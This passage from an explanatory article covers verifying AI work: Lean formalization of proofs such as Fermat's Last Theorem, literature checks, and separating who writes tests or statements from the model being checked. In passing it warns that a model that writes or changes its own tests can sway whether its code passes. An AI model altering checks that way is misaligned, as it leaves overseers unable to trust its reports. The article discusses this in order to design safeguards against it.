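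Formal checking may soon cover much more of this work. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days in September 2026, and that experts accepted the result. By November, Anthropic said the same task took 30 hours. Axiom Math, a startup, formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages, and reported finding 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. But quality varies. Meta claimed in a May paper to have formalized 26 textbooks, and the results were full of errors.

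Even a complete formal proof doesn't establish that a result is new. Scientific American reports that two of the most exciting results in an earlier OpenAI paper used ideas from recent research without properly citing it. Someone has to search the literature to detect such omissions.

### Who chooses and interprets the evidence

All of these checks can still fail because the model may choose the evidence and interpret it. If a model misreads a request, the program it writes and its tests for that program can contain the same mistake. A model that wrongly identifies Sydney as the capital of Australia may search for "Sydney capital city history" and treat any page about Sydney as confirmation. Models can also ignore good evidence, as they often did in the study of medical images even when the prompt contained the coordinate that determined the answer.

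Outside evidence doesn't automatically remove a model's biases; its effect depends on which steps of the check the model controls. When a program runs fixed tests and accepts only code that passes all of them, the model can't reinterpret a failure as a success. It can still influence the outcome if it writes or changes the tests, so someone else should write them from the original request, preferably before the model answers.

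Aletheia's results on the Erdős problems show how much it could help to have mathematicians, rather than the model, write the formal statements. Suppose the model could translate every valid argument into Lean. If it also wrote the statements and repeated its misreadings, Lean would reject the flawed solutions but accept 63 others, of which only 13 (21%) solved the intended problem and 50 solved an unintended version. If mathematicians wrote the statements correctly, only those 13 would pass.

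This division of work also saves effort. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains about 13 million lines of code, too many for anyone to read in full. To trust the theorem, a mathematician needs to examine only its formal statement and the definitions behind it, because the kernel checks the steps of the proof. The corrections in *Formal Conjectures* show that even experts get such statements wrong, but their short length makes them much easier to review than the proof.

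For factual questions, a developer could separate the steps. One model would write a search query from the question alone. A second model, also not shown the proposed answer, would read the retrieved pages and report what they state and where. A program could then compare this report with the proposed answer. This would limit the generator's influence over the search and its interpretation, as the visual test that separates rival answers does for images. The two models could still misread the same passage, and if the pages are wrong, the procedure will confirm a wrong answer or reject a right one.
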